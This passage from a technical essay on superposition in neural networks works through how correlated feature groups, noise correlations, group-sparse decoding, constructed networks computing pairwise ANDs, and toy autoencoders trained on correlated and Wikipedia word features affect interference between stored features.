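A single feature would also have a ratio of 15.8 in a layer with only four other active features, since √(1,000/4) is 15.8. The 40 outside features behave like four because they come in four groups. The gain over a ratio of 5 therefore comes from the statistics of the text, which contains fewer independent topics than features. The Christmas group could gain more from overlap only if it overlapped more than the groups it competes with, and this would lower those groups' ratios.

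### Groups whose members are sometimes active alone

Features that are always active together amount to one feature. If no text mentions Christmas without snow, the activations depend only on whether the whole group is active. A network with a single feature, whose direction is the sum of the ten features' directions, would produce identical activations on every input. No decoder could distinguish the ten features, and there would be no reason to. So far, the model only repeats one fact at a larger amplitude and doesn't compress anything.

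Once the members of a group can occur separately, they become distinct features, and overlap makes them harder to tell apart. Suppose that either Christmas or December is active, but not both. The natural test is to project the activations onto the difference between their directions, a vector of length √(2(1 − c)). Other members of the group do not affect the result, because they overlap equally with both. The projection is 1 − c if Christmas is active and −(1 − c) if December is, and the interference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − c)L/m). A decoder that uses the sign of the projection confuses the two in about 0.02% of cases when they are orthogonal, 0.15% at an overlap of 0.3, and 13% at 0.9. As the overlap approaches 1, the difference vector shrinks to zero and the decoder's accuracy falls to chance.

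In a more realistic case, each member is active half the time when the topic comes up, independently of the others, so half of the texts that mention Christmas also mention snow. At an overlap of 0.3, each other active member adds 0.3 to the Christmas readout. On average, 4.5 of the other nine are active, which adds 1.35 whether or not the text mentions Christmas. The coherent addition that helped in the first model now causes false positives. A text that mentions December, snow, presents and two other members but not Christmas has a Christmas readout of 1.5, higher than the readout of 1 for a text that mentions only Christmas.

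A threshold set for texts on this topic could allow for the average interference of 1.35, but not for its variation. The number of other active members has a standard deviation of 1.5, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.45 to the readout and raises the total standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.49. Christmas still adds 1 to the readout when it is present, which is 2.0 times the total standard deviation, compared with 5 times for orthogonal members.

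The network can recover most of this loss by using a separate readout direction for Christmas, namely the part of the feature's direction that is orthogonal to the other nine members. The squared length of that part is (1 − c)S/(S − c), or 0.76 at an overlap of 0.3, which gives a ratio of 4.4. At an overlap of 0.9, the ratio is only 1.7. Moderate overlap therefore lowers the ratio only a little for a network that can choose its readout directions freely, but a lot for one with tied readouts.

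Averaging also works less well when each member is active only half the time, because the average then depends on how many members are active. On texts about Christmas, the average for orthogonal members has a mean of 0.5. Variation in the number of active members contributes a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 0.063 from outside features, so the ratio of signal to error is 2.9 instead of 15.8. An overlap of 0.3 raises the ratio only to 3.1, because coherent addition amplifies this variation along with the signal. On texts about other topics, no member is active, and the only error is interference from outside features. The mean signal on Christmas texts is 7.9 times this interference for orthogonal members and 15.2 times at an overlap of 0.3. Overlap therefore still helps reject texts about other topics, even though it makes the members harder to tell apart.

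The average may also help a network estimate whether the Christmas feature is active, since the topic makes that feature more likely. This prediction would be useful even without any interference to average out.

### Neurons with shared noise

Neuroscientists encountered the limit on averaging when they compared single neurons with whole animals. Single neurons often detect small differences between stimuli as well as the animal does. This is surprising because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies between presentations, and pooling many neurons should remove most of this noise, making the animal far more sensitive than any of its neurons. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while repeating the same stimuli. The correlation between the two neurons'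 spike counts averaged only 0.12, but the paper's theoretical analysis showed that such a weak correlation can substantially limit what a pool of neurons can signal.

The variance formula for the ten readouts also applies to these neurons, with the noise correlation in place of the overlap. If every pair has a correlation of 0.12, averaging 100 neurons reduces the noise variance to 0.129 of that of a single neuron, the same reduction as averaging about 7.8 independent neurons. Averaging an unlimited number would be equivalent to averaging 8.3 independent ones and would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 2.9. Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016), in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, give typical mean correlations of 0.01 to 0.2 and point out that any positive correlation puts a similar limit on the benefit of averaging.

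The analogy with pooled neurons supports the model's account of averaging, but it does not show that the signal-to-interference ratio has a ceiling. Adding a neuron to the pool does not make the other neurons respond more strongly to the stimulus, so the average signal stays the same while the noise levels off. In superposition, the overlap between features that makes their interference correlated also adds to the signal.

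Later work found that the pattern of the correlations can matter more than their average size. Its usual measure is linear Fisher information,

I = sᵀQ⁻¹s

where s lists how much each neuron's mean response changes per unit change in the stimulus, and Q is the covariance matrix of the noise. The reciprocal 1/I is the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus. For the ten readouts, with the group's value as the stimulus, I equals KSm/L, which is the square of the ratio for the average. This confirms that in such a symmetric group, no weighting of the readouts improves on the plain average.

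The plain average is often a poor decoder for neurons, because they respond differently. Kohn and colleagues describe a population in which each neuron prefers a different stimulus value. When the neurons are arranged by preference, their responses form a hill whose position indicates the stimulus. If all pairs of neurons are equally correlated, the shared noise moves the hill up and down but not sideways, and an optimal decoder loses almost no information. If neurons with similar preferences share more noise than others, the noise distorts the hill and the estimate of its position varies. If the neurons' response curves also have the same shape, the information then reaches a limit no matter how many neurons there are. The review *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reports that recordings from the retina and cortex also contain correlations that improve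 coding.

Shared interference in a feature group also affects some decoders and not others. It moves all ten readouts up or down together, as the group's signal does, so it limits a decoder that has to detect the topic, but it cancels when a decoder compares Christmas with December. This cancellation can be a pure gain for neurons, but it gives no net benefit for features with overlapping directions. As the overlap grows, the signal in the difference shrinks in proportion to 1 − c, while the interference shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − c).

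The most damaging noise is indistinguishable from a change in the stimulus. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) called the resulting correlations differential correlations. As *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* explains, they considered a noise covariance of the form

Q = Q₀ + η ssᵀ

in which the information I₀ under Q₀ alone grows without limit as the population grows. The information under the full covariance is

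I = I₀ / (1 + ηI₀)

and never exceeds 1/η. The formula is easier to understand through its reciprocal, 1/I = 1/I₀ + η. The second term acts like a random variation of the stimulus itself, with variance η, and more neurons reduce only the first. If η is 0.01 and I₀ is 250, the value for ten orthogonal readouts, the information falls to 71 and the ratio from 15.8 to 8.5. No number of readouts could raise the ratio above 10.

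Moreno-Bote and colleagues also proposed that only differential correlations can limit information. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* notes that their proof covered only particular covariance matrices. It finds that the proposal holds when increasingly large samples of neurons are drawn from one fixed population, but does not hold exactly in general. Le and Wei (2026) describe an emerging view that shared noise in the signal's direction is the key limit on coding capacity.

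One likely origin of this noise is the neurons' input. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* observes that cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise together with its signal. The inherited noise looks exactly like the signal, so adding cortical neurons cannot average it away. Similarly, if an early layer of a language model wrongly activates all ten features on a text that isn't about Christmas, the ten readouts agree perfectly and a later layer cannot average out the error.

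Random outside features do not cause errors of this kind, but a feature related to the whole group can come close. Suppose the feature "mentions a public holiday" points in the mean direction of ten orthogonal members. When active, it adds 0.32 to their average readout, five times the standard deviation of the interference from the 40 random features. The assumption that outside directions are random is therefore most likely to fail for closely related topics, and there the calculation overstates the benefit of averaging.

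### Decoders that know the groups

Compressed sensing provides exact results on how much width a decoder can save by using groups. Groups save width because they reduce the number of sets of active features that the decoder has to consider. If the 100,000 features in the example form 10,000 groups of ten, and four complete groups are active, that number falls from about 2⁵⁰⁵ to about 2⁴⁹.

Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, build on a theorem by Blumensath and Davies that relates this number to the width. Suppose that the k active features always form one of N allowed sets. Random directions then preserve the squared length of every allowed combination of features to within a fraction δ, with a probability of at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, if

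m ≥ (2/(Cδ²)) · [ln(2N) + k ln(12/δ) + t]

where C is a positive constant. This is the restricted isometry property from the previous section, limited to the allowed sets. With a active groups out of G, each with K members, the condition becomes

m ≥ (2/(Cδ²)) · [a ln(2G/a) + aK ln(12/δ) + t]

A decoder that uses the groups needs a width on the order of aK + a ln(G/a), while one that ignores them needs a width on the order of aK ln(G/a). Once the group size K exceeds ln(G/a), the width needed with known groups is proportional to the number of active features, aK.

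The bracket in the general condition has a term for finding the active set and a term for estimating the values of its members. Groups reduce only the first. The constant C makes the absolute widths uninformative, but the brackets are comparable. For δ = 0.1 and leaving out t, they are:

| How the 40 active features occur | Bits needed to specify the set | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| In any combination | 505 | 542 |
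| Eight groups with five of ten members active in each | 155 | 300 |
| Four complete groups | 49 | 226 |

Complete groups reduce the bits by a factor of ten but the bracket by a factor of only 2.4, because the decoder still has to estimate 40 separate values. If all members of a group always had the same value, each group would be a single feature again, so four values would be enough and the bracket would fall to 54, a tenth of the original. The middle row is closer to features such as Christmas and snow, which often but not always occur together. In that row, the structure still reduces the bracket by almost half.

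Baraniuk and colleagues' decoder is a variant of the CoSaMP algorithm that resembles matching pursuit but selects whole groups. At each step, it sums the squared readouts within each group. It adds the groups with the largest totals to those it selected before, estimates all their values together by least squares, keeps the best groups and subtracts their contribution. If random directions satisfy the isometry condition for sums of four allowed combinations with δ of at most 0.1, each step at least halves the error bound, down to a small multiple of any noise in the activations.

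A decoder can also pool a group's evidence by adding its squared readouts. In the example with four complete groups and random directions, an active group totals about 10.4 and an inactive one about 0.4. The largest total among the nearly 10,000 inactive groups is typically about 1.4, so the decoder easily finds the four active groups. Testing the same features one at a time with a threshold of 0.5 produced about 620 false positives. Unlike the average, the sum of squares also works when the members have different values or signs.

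In one of their simulations, Baraniuk and colleagues took 960 measurements of a signal of 4,096 values, divided into 64 blocks of 64. Six blocks were active, so there were 2.5 measurements per nonzero value. The block-based version of CoSaMP recovered the signal, while ordinary CoSaMP produced spurious nonzero values and underestimated the real ones. Over repeated trials, ordinary CoSaMP needed about five measurements per nonzero value to match the block-based version.

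A hierarchy of features can also save width. A text that mentions Christmas necessarily mentions a holiday, so some features are active only if a more general one is. Baraniuk and colleagues analyse a binary tree in which a value can be nonzero only if the one above it is. For a given number of active values, the number of allowed sets has a limit that does not depend on the size of the tree, and a width proportional to the number of active values is enough. For 40 active features, specifying the set takes at most 80 bits. The result shows that a hierarchy can be nearly as useful to a decoder as complete groups, although features of text do not form one neat binary tree.

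All of these savings require a decoder that has the group structure built in. The block-based algorithm is given the features' groups and directions and does not learn either from the activations. For a single group, a network could store this information in one vector of weights, the mean direction. To select groups by their squared readouts, it would need the membership of every group and a nonlinear step that combines the readouts within each.

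Small errors in the assumed structure do little harm. Baraniuk and colleagues show that if the true signal is close to an allowed one, the recovery error grows by at most a bounded factor. If the signal has no such structure, the decoder needs the same order of width as one that ignores groups, and its error still depends on how well the assumed groups can approximate the signal. A network that treated Christmas and snow as a fixed pair would therefore do well on most winter texts and make its mistakes on those that mention only one.

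## Constructed networks that average over neurons

A network can also represent a single quantity with many neurons and average their outputs. In some networks with hand-chosen weights, averaging provably keeps interference small. These networks compute new features, such as whether a text mentions both Christmas and snow, instead of only storing existing ones.

### Why a stored feature gains nothing from more neurons

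Suppose one neuron carries the Christmas feature, so its direction is 1 on that neuron and 0 on all others. Rotating the activations can spread the feature evenly over 100 neurons, with 0.1 on each. As in the earlier example with two features, the rotation leaves every overlap unchanged, so reading Christmas from 100 neurons gives the same interference as reading it from one.

Adding a layer with more neurons doesn't help either if those neurons are linear, because their average is still a single projection of the original activations. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that no choice of readout directions avoids the interference. If every readout has a signal of 1 for its own feature, the mean squared overlap with the other features' directions cannot fall below the minimum derived earlier for tied readouts.

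A ReLU on each neuron changes this, because the average is then no longer a projection of the original activations. Each neuron can remove small interference before the averaging, and a threshold applied to the average can return exactly 0 or 1.

### Reading every pairwise AND from shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider d features that are each 0 or 1, with at most k active at once. They construct a layer from which linear readouts can recover the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. (Their paper uses m for the number of features and d for the number of neurons, the reverse of the notation here.)

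The obvious way to compute whether both features in a pair are active is to use one neuron per pair. For example, a neuron that adds the values of the Christmas and snow features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU outputs 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Covering every pair of d features takes d(d − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

Hänni and colleagues instead assign each neuron a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability p. The neuron adds the values of the features in its subset, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 0 if at most one feature in the subset is active, 1 if two are active and 2 if three are. A single neuron's output cannot show which two features were active. To read the AND of Christmas and snow, the network averages all neurons whose subsets contain both.

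With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, about 25 neurons contain both Christmas and snow, since 10,000 × 0.05² = 25. When five features are active, each of these neurons gives a wrong output if the other active features in its subset push the sum too high.

| Christmas and snow | Chance that one neuron is wrong | Average of 25 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 14% | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
| One active | 19% | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
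| Neither active | 2% | 0.02 ± 0.03 |

When only Christmas is active, a single neuron has the same mean error as the average, 0.20, but its error is usually 0 and occasionally 1 or more. Averaging over neurons makes the error small and nearly constant, so a threshold can remove it. If the network used only one neuron for each pair, an input would produce about 12,000 false positives among the 499,500 pairs. With the average and a threshold just below 1, there is less than one false positive per thousand random inputs. There are practically no misses, because other active features can only raise the average.

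The errors average out because the subsets are independent. If the text also mentions a bridge, the bridge feature belongs to about one in twenty of the 25 neurons, and its presence in one neuron's subset doesn't change its chance of being in another's. The proof sets p to log² d/√m so that about log⁴ d neurons contain each pair, which is enough to ensure that no pair has too few.

### How many neurons the construction needs

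If each input feature has its own dimension and the number of active features is fixed, a width of order log⁸ d/ε² keeps every error below ε. This width grows far more slowly than d², but Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.2 and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives about 620 billion neurons, more than the 500 billion pairs of features. The illustration above needs far fewer neurons per pair because it allows rare failures, whereas the theorem covers every sufficiently sparse input.

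The count also changes when the input features are in superposition. Each neuron then reads its subset from overlapping directions and picks up interference through every feature in the subset, active or not. With random directions, this interference has a variance of about pdk/m. Each pair of features must appear in the subsets of enough neurons, so p must be at least about 1/√m. The variance is therefore at least about dk/m^(3/2), which is small only if m is larger than (dk)^(2/3).

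This simple calculation agrees with Hänni and colleagues' main result of d^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. For a million features, d^(2/3) is 10,000. Their theorem for a single layer, which allows a specially constructed encoding of the inputs, gives a smaller width of order √d. They need the larger exponent for networks with many layers.

### Error correction between layers

Interference accumulates when one layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. A readout of 0.2 for an absent feature is harmless by itself, but a neuron in the next layer adds many such readouts, so its output can have a larger error. Hänni and colleagues note that the error could grow exponentially with depth. They prevent this by inserting a layer after each layer of ANDs to restore clean values.

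The correction layer assigns each feature a random set of about √(m/k) neurons, with a random sign on each. It reads every feature from the noisy activations, adds the readout to that feature's neurons with the assigned signs, and rounds each neuron's total to a whole number between −2 and 2. A sum of ReLUs can do the rounding by forming a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number. If the interference on a neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes all of it. The only interference left comes from features that share neurons in the new code, and it is of order √(k/m) however many layers came before.

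Rounding fails if three or more active features share a neuron and their total falls outside the range. The expected number of such neurons is of order k^(3/2)/√m, so the proof requires k to be below about m^(1/3). With 1,000 neurons, the limit is about ten active features. The features must also be binary, because rounding would erase a feature with a value of 0.3.

The earlier example of 40 active features among 100,000 in 1,000 dimensions is far outside this range. Each neuron would add up 500 readouts, each with interference of about 0.2. With random signs, the total interference would have a standard deviation of 4.5, too large for rounding to recover the correct values. By the same calculation, with only four active features and a safety margin of four standard deviations, the layer needs more than roughly 80,000 neurons before it can hold more features than neurons.

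Hänni and colleagues state that a network with correction layers and width d^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, can imitate a sparse Boolean circuit of width d. The network needs twice the circuit's depth and works on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. There is only weak evidence that language models correct errors in a similar way.

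### Limits on computing in superposition

A layer can store exponentially many sparse features but cannot compute that many. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves this by counting parameters. If a network architecture can compute any ordered list of q ANDs, its parameters must determine which list it computes. The same q ANDs can be ordered in q! ways, and each order needs different parameters. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(q!) bits, which is of order q log q.

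For 100,000 ANDs, this is about 1.5 million bits. If the network has two square weight matrices with 4 bits per weight, it needs at least 436 neurons. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight needs a width of order √(q log q), so a layer of m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. The bounds grow at the same rate if the network may make mistakes on a fixed fraction, below one half, of a suitable set of inputs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven bound is weaker.

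The construction for all pairs does not violate this limit, even though it offers about d²/2 ANDs with as few as √d neurons. It always computes the same set of ANDs, so its parameters do not have to specify which ones. The ANDs are also available only to readouts, whose weights are not included in the neuron count. In Adler and Shavit's setting, the network has to write the requested outputs back into a compressed layer that the next layer can use.

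Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the limit, with a width of order √q log q. Most of their ANDs use what they call output channels, in which each AND has its own random set of neurons that receives both of its input features. A neuron in the set passes on a signal only if it receives both inputs. The network averages over the set to weaken the interference from overlapping channels, then encodes the result in a new random code and removes the remaining interference with a threshold. A feature that takes part in many ANDs would interfere with too many channels, so the network instead gives each such feature a reusable random set of neurons, as Hänni and colleagues do.

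These networks make no errors, but the basic version allows only two active features. Extending it to k active features multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ log d. For 40 active features, 2ᵏ alone is about a trillion.

Averaging is not always necessary. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network that reads each pair of features with one projection and one threshold. The network projects onto the sum of the two feature directions. Without interference the result is 0, 1 or 2, and the threshold lies between 1 and 2. For random directions and very sparse features, the required width is between 2k ln d and 16k ln d. With 40 active features among 100,000, the network starts to succeed near 4,100 dimensions with the best threshold and near 6,200 with a threshold of 1.5, according to the paper's finite-size formulas.

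The constant depends partly on the definition of success. Making all outputs correct with high probability takes fewer dimensions than bringing the expected number of errors close to zero, because errors cluster. Each feature's readout is part of many pairs, so one unusually large error in it can make all of those pairs wrong at once. In an extreme simulation with 1,024 active features among 1,024⁶⁴, none of the 4,096 sampled inputs produced an error, although the expected number of errors per input was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Almost all of that expected number came from inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

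### What carries over to related features

The all-pairs construction works for both related and unrelated features, because its guarantee covers every input with at most k active features. Suppose a text mentions Christmas and December but not snow. December belongs to about one of the 25 neurons that contain both Christmas and snow, so it adds about 0.05 to their average, the same as an unrelated feature like "bridge" would. The network doesn't benefit from Christmas and December tending to occur together.

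This protection depends on the random subsets. If December belonged to all 25 neurons, they would all output 1 on this text, and their average would wrongly indicate snow. Averaging over more such neurons would not help. A trained network that places related features on the same neurons could have this problem on the texts where those features occur.

Averaging over a feature group is more exposed to shared errors than averaging over neurons. The readouts belong to different features, and those with positively overlapping directions pick up correlated interference, which limits the gain as calculated earlier. Li and colleagues show that the worst case described earlier, in which the active features' directions align with one readout, also raises the width needed to compute pairwise ANDs to order k² ln d. This case is very unlikely for random directions, but in a group with overlapping directions,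 the features that align also tend to be active together. Li and colleagues leave open whether the computation is reliable for correlated or learned feature directions.

Error correction can help a group whose directions are nearly orthogonal, because it removes the small errors in its members' readouts before a later layer combines them. When the directions overlap more, it can make errors larger. At an overlap of 0.3, for example, two active members raise the readout of an absent third member to 0.6, which rounding then increases to 1.

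### Whether training finds such codes

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues prove that even random weights make every pairwise AND readable if the layer is wide enough. The readout for a pair adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the rest. If only one feature is active, the two sets of neurons cancel on average. If both are active, the features' contributions reinforce each other on the neurons with matching signs, and the total is positive. A probe can therefore find the AND of Christmas and snow in a network that never learned to compute it and doesn't use it.

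Small trained networks show some of the same mechanisms. Shi and colleagues report that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found output channels in two-layer networks trained on sparse pairwise ANDs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) finds that the circuits learned for the all-pairs task itself are dense, unlike the sparse constructions. Its model does not approach the theoretical limits, because it restricts only the number of neurons and allows many parameters.

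The loss function can determine whether a network spreads features over neurons. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With squared error, the networks computed half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test this encoding, the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, and the second feature then had the largest output in every pair they tested.

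Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast in 400 small networks. With squared error, the mean squared interference of the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum. With fourth-power error, it was within 0.02% of the minimum, about as low as for random directions.

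## Toy models trained on correlated features

In 2022 experiments on small networks, features that were active together were given directions at right angles whenever there was room. When small networks were later trained on words from Wikipedia, the directions for related words overlapped a great deal, and the overlap made reconstruction of the words more accurate. The two results are compatible because related features overlap when a layer is too narrow or when training penalises large weights. The overlap helps because related words predict one another.

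### Pairs that are always or never active together

Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU autoencoder on features that came in sets. The features in a correlated set were either all zero or all active, and each active feature took an independent random value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time. With two pairs of features and two dimensions, the models placed the members of a correlated pair at right angles and the members of an anticorrelated pair in opposite directions.

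Three correlated pairs do not fit at right angles in two dimensions, and the models instead arranged the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Six independent features do not form a hexagon. When the pairs were active more often, some pairs each merged into a single direction.

A calculation for one pair of features in one dimension shows why the best arrangement depends on the correlation. The table gives the mean total squared error on inputs where the pair is active, with values distributed as in the experiment and no bias.

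| Arrangement | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Opposite directions | 0.33 | 0 |
| Only one feature stored | 0.33 | 0.17 |

If two features that always occur together share a direction, the decoder returns the average of their values for both. This average is usually a reasonable estimate, but it loses the difference between them. Giving each feature its own orthogonal direction removes the error, so that is still best when the model has enough dimensions.

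Merging amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most and drops the rest. For a pair with values f₁ and f₂, it keeps (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and drops (f₁ − f₂)/√2. In Elhage and colleagues' experiment with three pairs, no pair merged when each was active on less than about 5% of inputs. One pair merged between about 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three between 25% and 50%. At higher frequencies, the solution became equivalent to PCA. The researchers concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary, with PCA better for strongly correlated features and superposition better for sparse ones.

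Larger models also tended to represent correlated features at right angles. With two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, so the overlap was between features of different sets. In three dimensions, two sets of three features often formed an octahedron, with each feature opposite a member of the other set. Early in training, these models found a solution like PCA's, and only later moved to the better arrangement.

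Elhage and colleagues suggested that if real networks behave like these toy models, researchers might be able to treat the features active on a particular kind of text as if they were not in superposition. Averaging the readouts for a group like Christmas, December and snow would then work well, but there would be no coherent addition.

However, the correlations in these experiments were quite simple. Prieto and colleagues point out that every principal component carried significant variance. For a rarely active pair, the difference (f₁ − f₂)/√2 has one eighth of the pair's total variance, and a model that drops this component can no longer distinguish the two features. In real text, many features are correlated with many others, and a few components can account for much of the variance.

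The pattern of correlations also affects how consistent the arrangement of features is from one trained model to the next. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small classifiers on each of several correlation patterns and compared the overlaps between their class directions. With six classes in two dimensions, the overlaps in two classifiers trained on the same pattern had an average correlation of 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.92 for inputs correlated across all classes. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Correlations across many features thus largely determine which features overlap, while pairwise correlations leave much of the arrangement to chance.

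### Words from Wikipedia as features

To study realistic correlations among known features, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on lists of words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words such as prepositions. Each word is one feature, with a value of 1 if it appears in a passage, no matter where or how often, and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this setting Bag-of-Words Superposition.

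Each sample is a passage of 20 consecutive records, where a record is a line or paragraph. Every such passage was used, which gave 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation. Neighbouring samples therefore share 19 records, so the data contain much less independent text than the same number of non-overlapping passages would.

The network is the ReLU autoencoder, and all words count equally in the loss. Prieto and colleagues varied the width m and compared the results with those of a linear autoencoder, which is the same network without the ReLU.

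They also divide superposition into two kinds. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it within the chosen tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. The earlier example of two independent rare features with directions +1 and −1 is non-linear superposition.

### When interference is proportional to the signal

Three features can fit into two dimensions without any error if one of them follows from the other two. Suppose Christmas and Easter are the only holidays in a collection of texts and no text mentions both. The feature "mentions a holiday" then always equals the sum of the Christmas and Easter features. A linear autoencoder with two dimensions reconstructs all three exactly, using these overlaps:

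| Readout | From Christmas | From Easter | From holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | ⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| Easter | −⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Holiday | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |

On a text about Christmas, the Christmas feature contributes ⅔ to its own readout and the holiday feature contributes the other ⅓. The Easter readout receives −⅓ from Christmas and ⅓ from holiday, which cancel, leaving no interference for a ReLU to filter out.

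The general argument is short. Subtract the mean from every feature value, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which the values vary, which is two for the three holiday features. The best linear autoencoder uses a matrix P = WᵀW that projects the feature values onto the m principal components with the largest variance. If the rank of Σ is at most m, the values already lie in that space and the projection leaves them unchanged. For feature i, this means

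Pᵢᵢ fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ fⱼ = fᵢ

where the second Σ denotes a sum. Rearranging gives the interference:

Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ fⱼ = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ

The interference is therefore proportional to the signal and adds exactly the part missing from the feature's own contribution. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

Feature activations in real text are only approximately low-rank, so PCA leaves some error. The mean squared error, summed over all features, equals the variance of the components PCA drops. Constructive interference therefore works better when the first m components contain more of the variance. It also depends on new texts having the same correlations as the training texts. For example, a text that mentions Diwali activates the holiday feature but not Christmas or Easter, and the autoencoder in the table returns ⅓ for Christmas, ⅓ for Easter and ⅔ for holiday.

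A ReLU with a negative bias would remove the two false values of ⅓, but it would also reduce the correct readouts on texts about Christmas or Easter. The two mechanisms can work together in one network, with overlap supplying some of the signal and the ReLU removing false positives.

### Why weight decay favours overlap

Weight decay favours overlap because, as mentioned earlier, the squared weights total m for the projection and about d for filtering with a ReLU. The squared lengths of all feature directions add up to the trace of WᵀW, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. A projection onto m dimensions has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so

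‖W‖² = trace(P) = m

In the holiday example, the three squared lengths are ⅔ each and add up to 2. Filtering needs a squared length of about 1 for each feature, because most of the signal has to come from the feature itself. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the squared lengths add up to 200, while filtering would need a total of about 10,000.

However, this comparison covers only the size of the weights. A network that filters interference can also reduce the total size of its weights by leaving out rare words. The projection is accurate only if the text has approximately low rank.

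Small weights also limit how much a word contributes to its own readout. In a tied autoencoder, a feature's coefficient in its own readout is the squared length of its direction. For the linear solution with 200 dimensions and 10,000 words, this coefficient averages 0.02. The rest of a typical word's reconstruction must come from other words or the bias.

The length of the directions helps explain why related features can avoid overlap in one setting and use it in another. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) analysed sparse autoencoders with tied weights, directions of length 1 and no bias. If two features with an overlap of c are both active, the first reads out as f₁ + c·f₂, which is correct only if c is zero. Training therefore pushes features that are active together towards right angles. A negative bias, a shorter readout vector or a separate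 readout direction can compensate for the extra c·f₂, so the overlap can remain.

Costa and Tolooshams also use the word "constructive" differently. They define the effective interference of two features as their overlap multiplied by the mean product of their values, and call it constructive if it is positive. They warn that a positive value does not imply a better reconstruction. For example, if two features have directions of length 1, an overlap of 0.3 and values of 1, their interference is constructive in this sense, but both readouts are 1.3 instead of 1.

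### A cycle of twelve features

Prieto and colleagues first tested their account on twelve synthetic features arranged in a cycle like the months of the year. Each sample has a random position on the cycle, and features near that position are more likely to be active. With the listed default settings, a feature at that position is active 95% of the time. The probability falls to 62% two months away, 12% three months away, and less than 0.1% six months away. On average, about 4.3 of the twelve features are active, so they are far from sparse.

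The linear autoencoder learned the principal components at every width. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder also reproduced the circular arrangement. Between six and ten dimensions, it placed the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference. With twelve dimensions, it gave each feature its own dimension.

Six dimensions are exactly enough to give each of the six opposite pairs its own dimension. Features half a cycle apart are well suited to sharing a dimension because they rarely occur together. With the default settings, both are active in about 0.5% of samples, compared with 13% if they were independent. The network therefore stopped relying on positive overlap between neighbouring months as soon as it had enough dimensions to use opposite pairs.

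Replacing the circle with a figure of eight or a sphere gave similar results. The overlaps in the ReLU model resembled those in the linear model at widths of two and three dimensions, but differed at larger widths.

### Months and other words

The months in Wikipedia also have cyclic correlations. January, for example, occurs more often with December and February than with August. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components, as did the month columns of the data. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. The months are therefore in linear superposition by Prieto and colleagues' definition.

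The score is high for a linear decoder. If all 10,000 words were independent and equally frequent, the average R² of a linear readout could not exceed 10% in this layer. But months are frequent words, and a linear solution gives more space to features with more variance. The researchers also trained the linear decoder separately, so its readout directions could avoid interference between months. The result shows that the months remain readable despite their overlap, but not how much the overlap contributes to the score.

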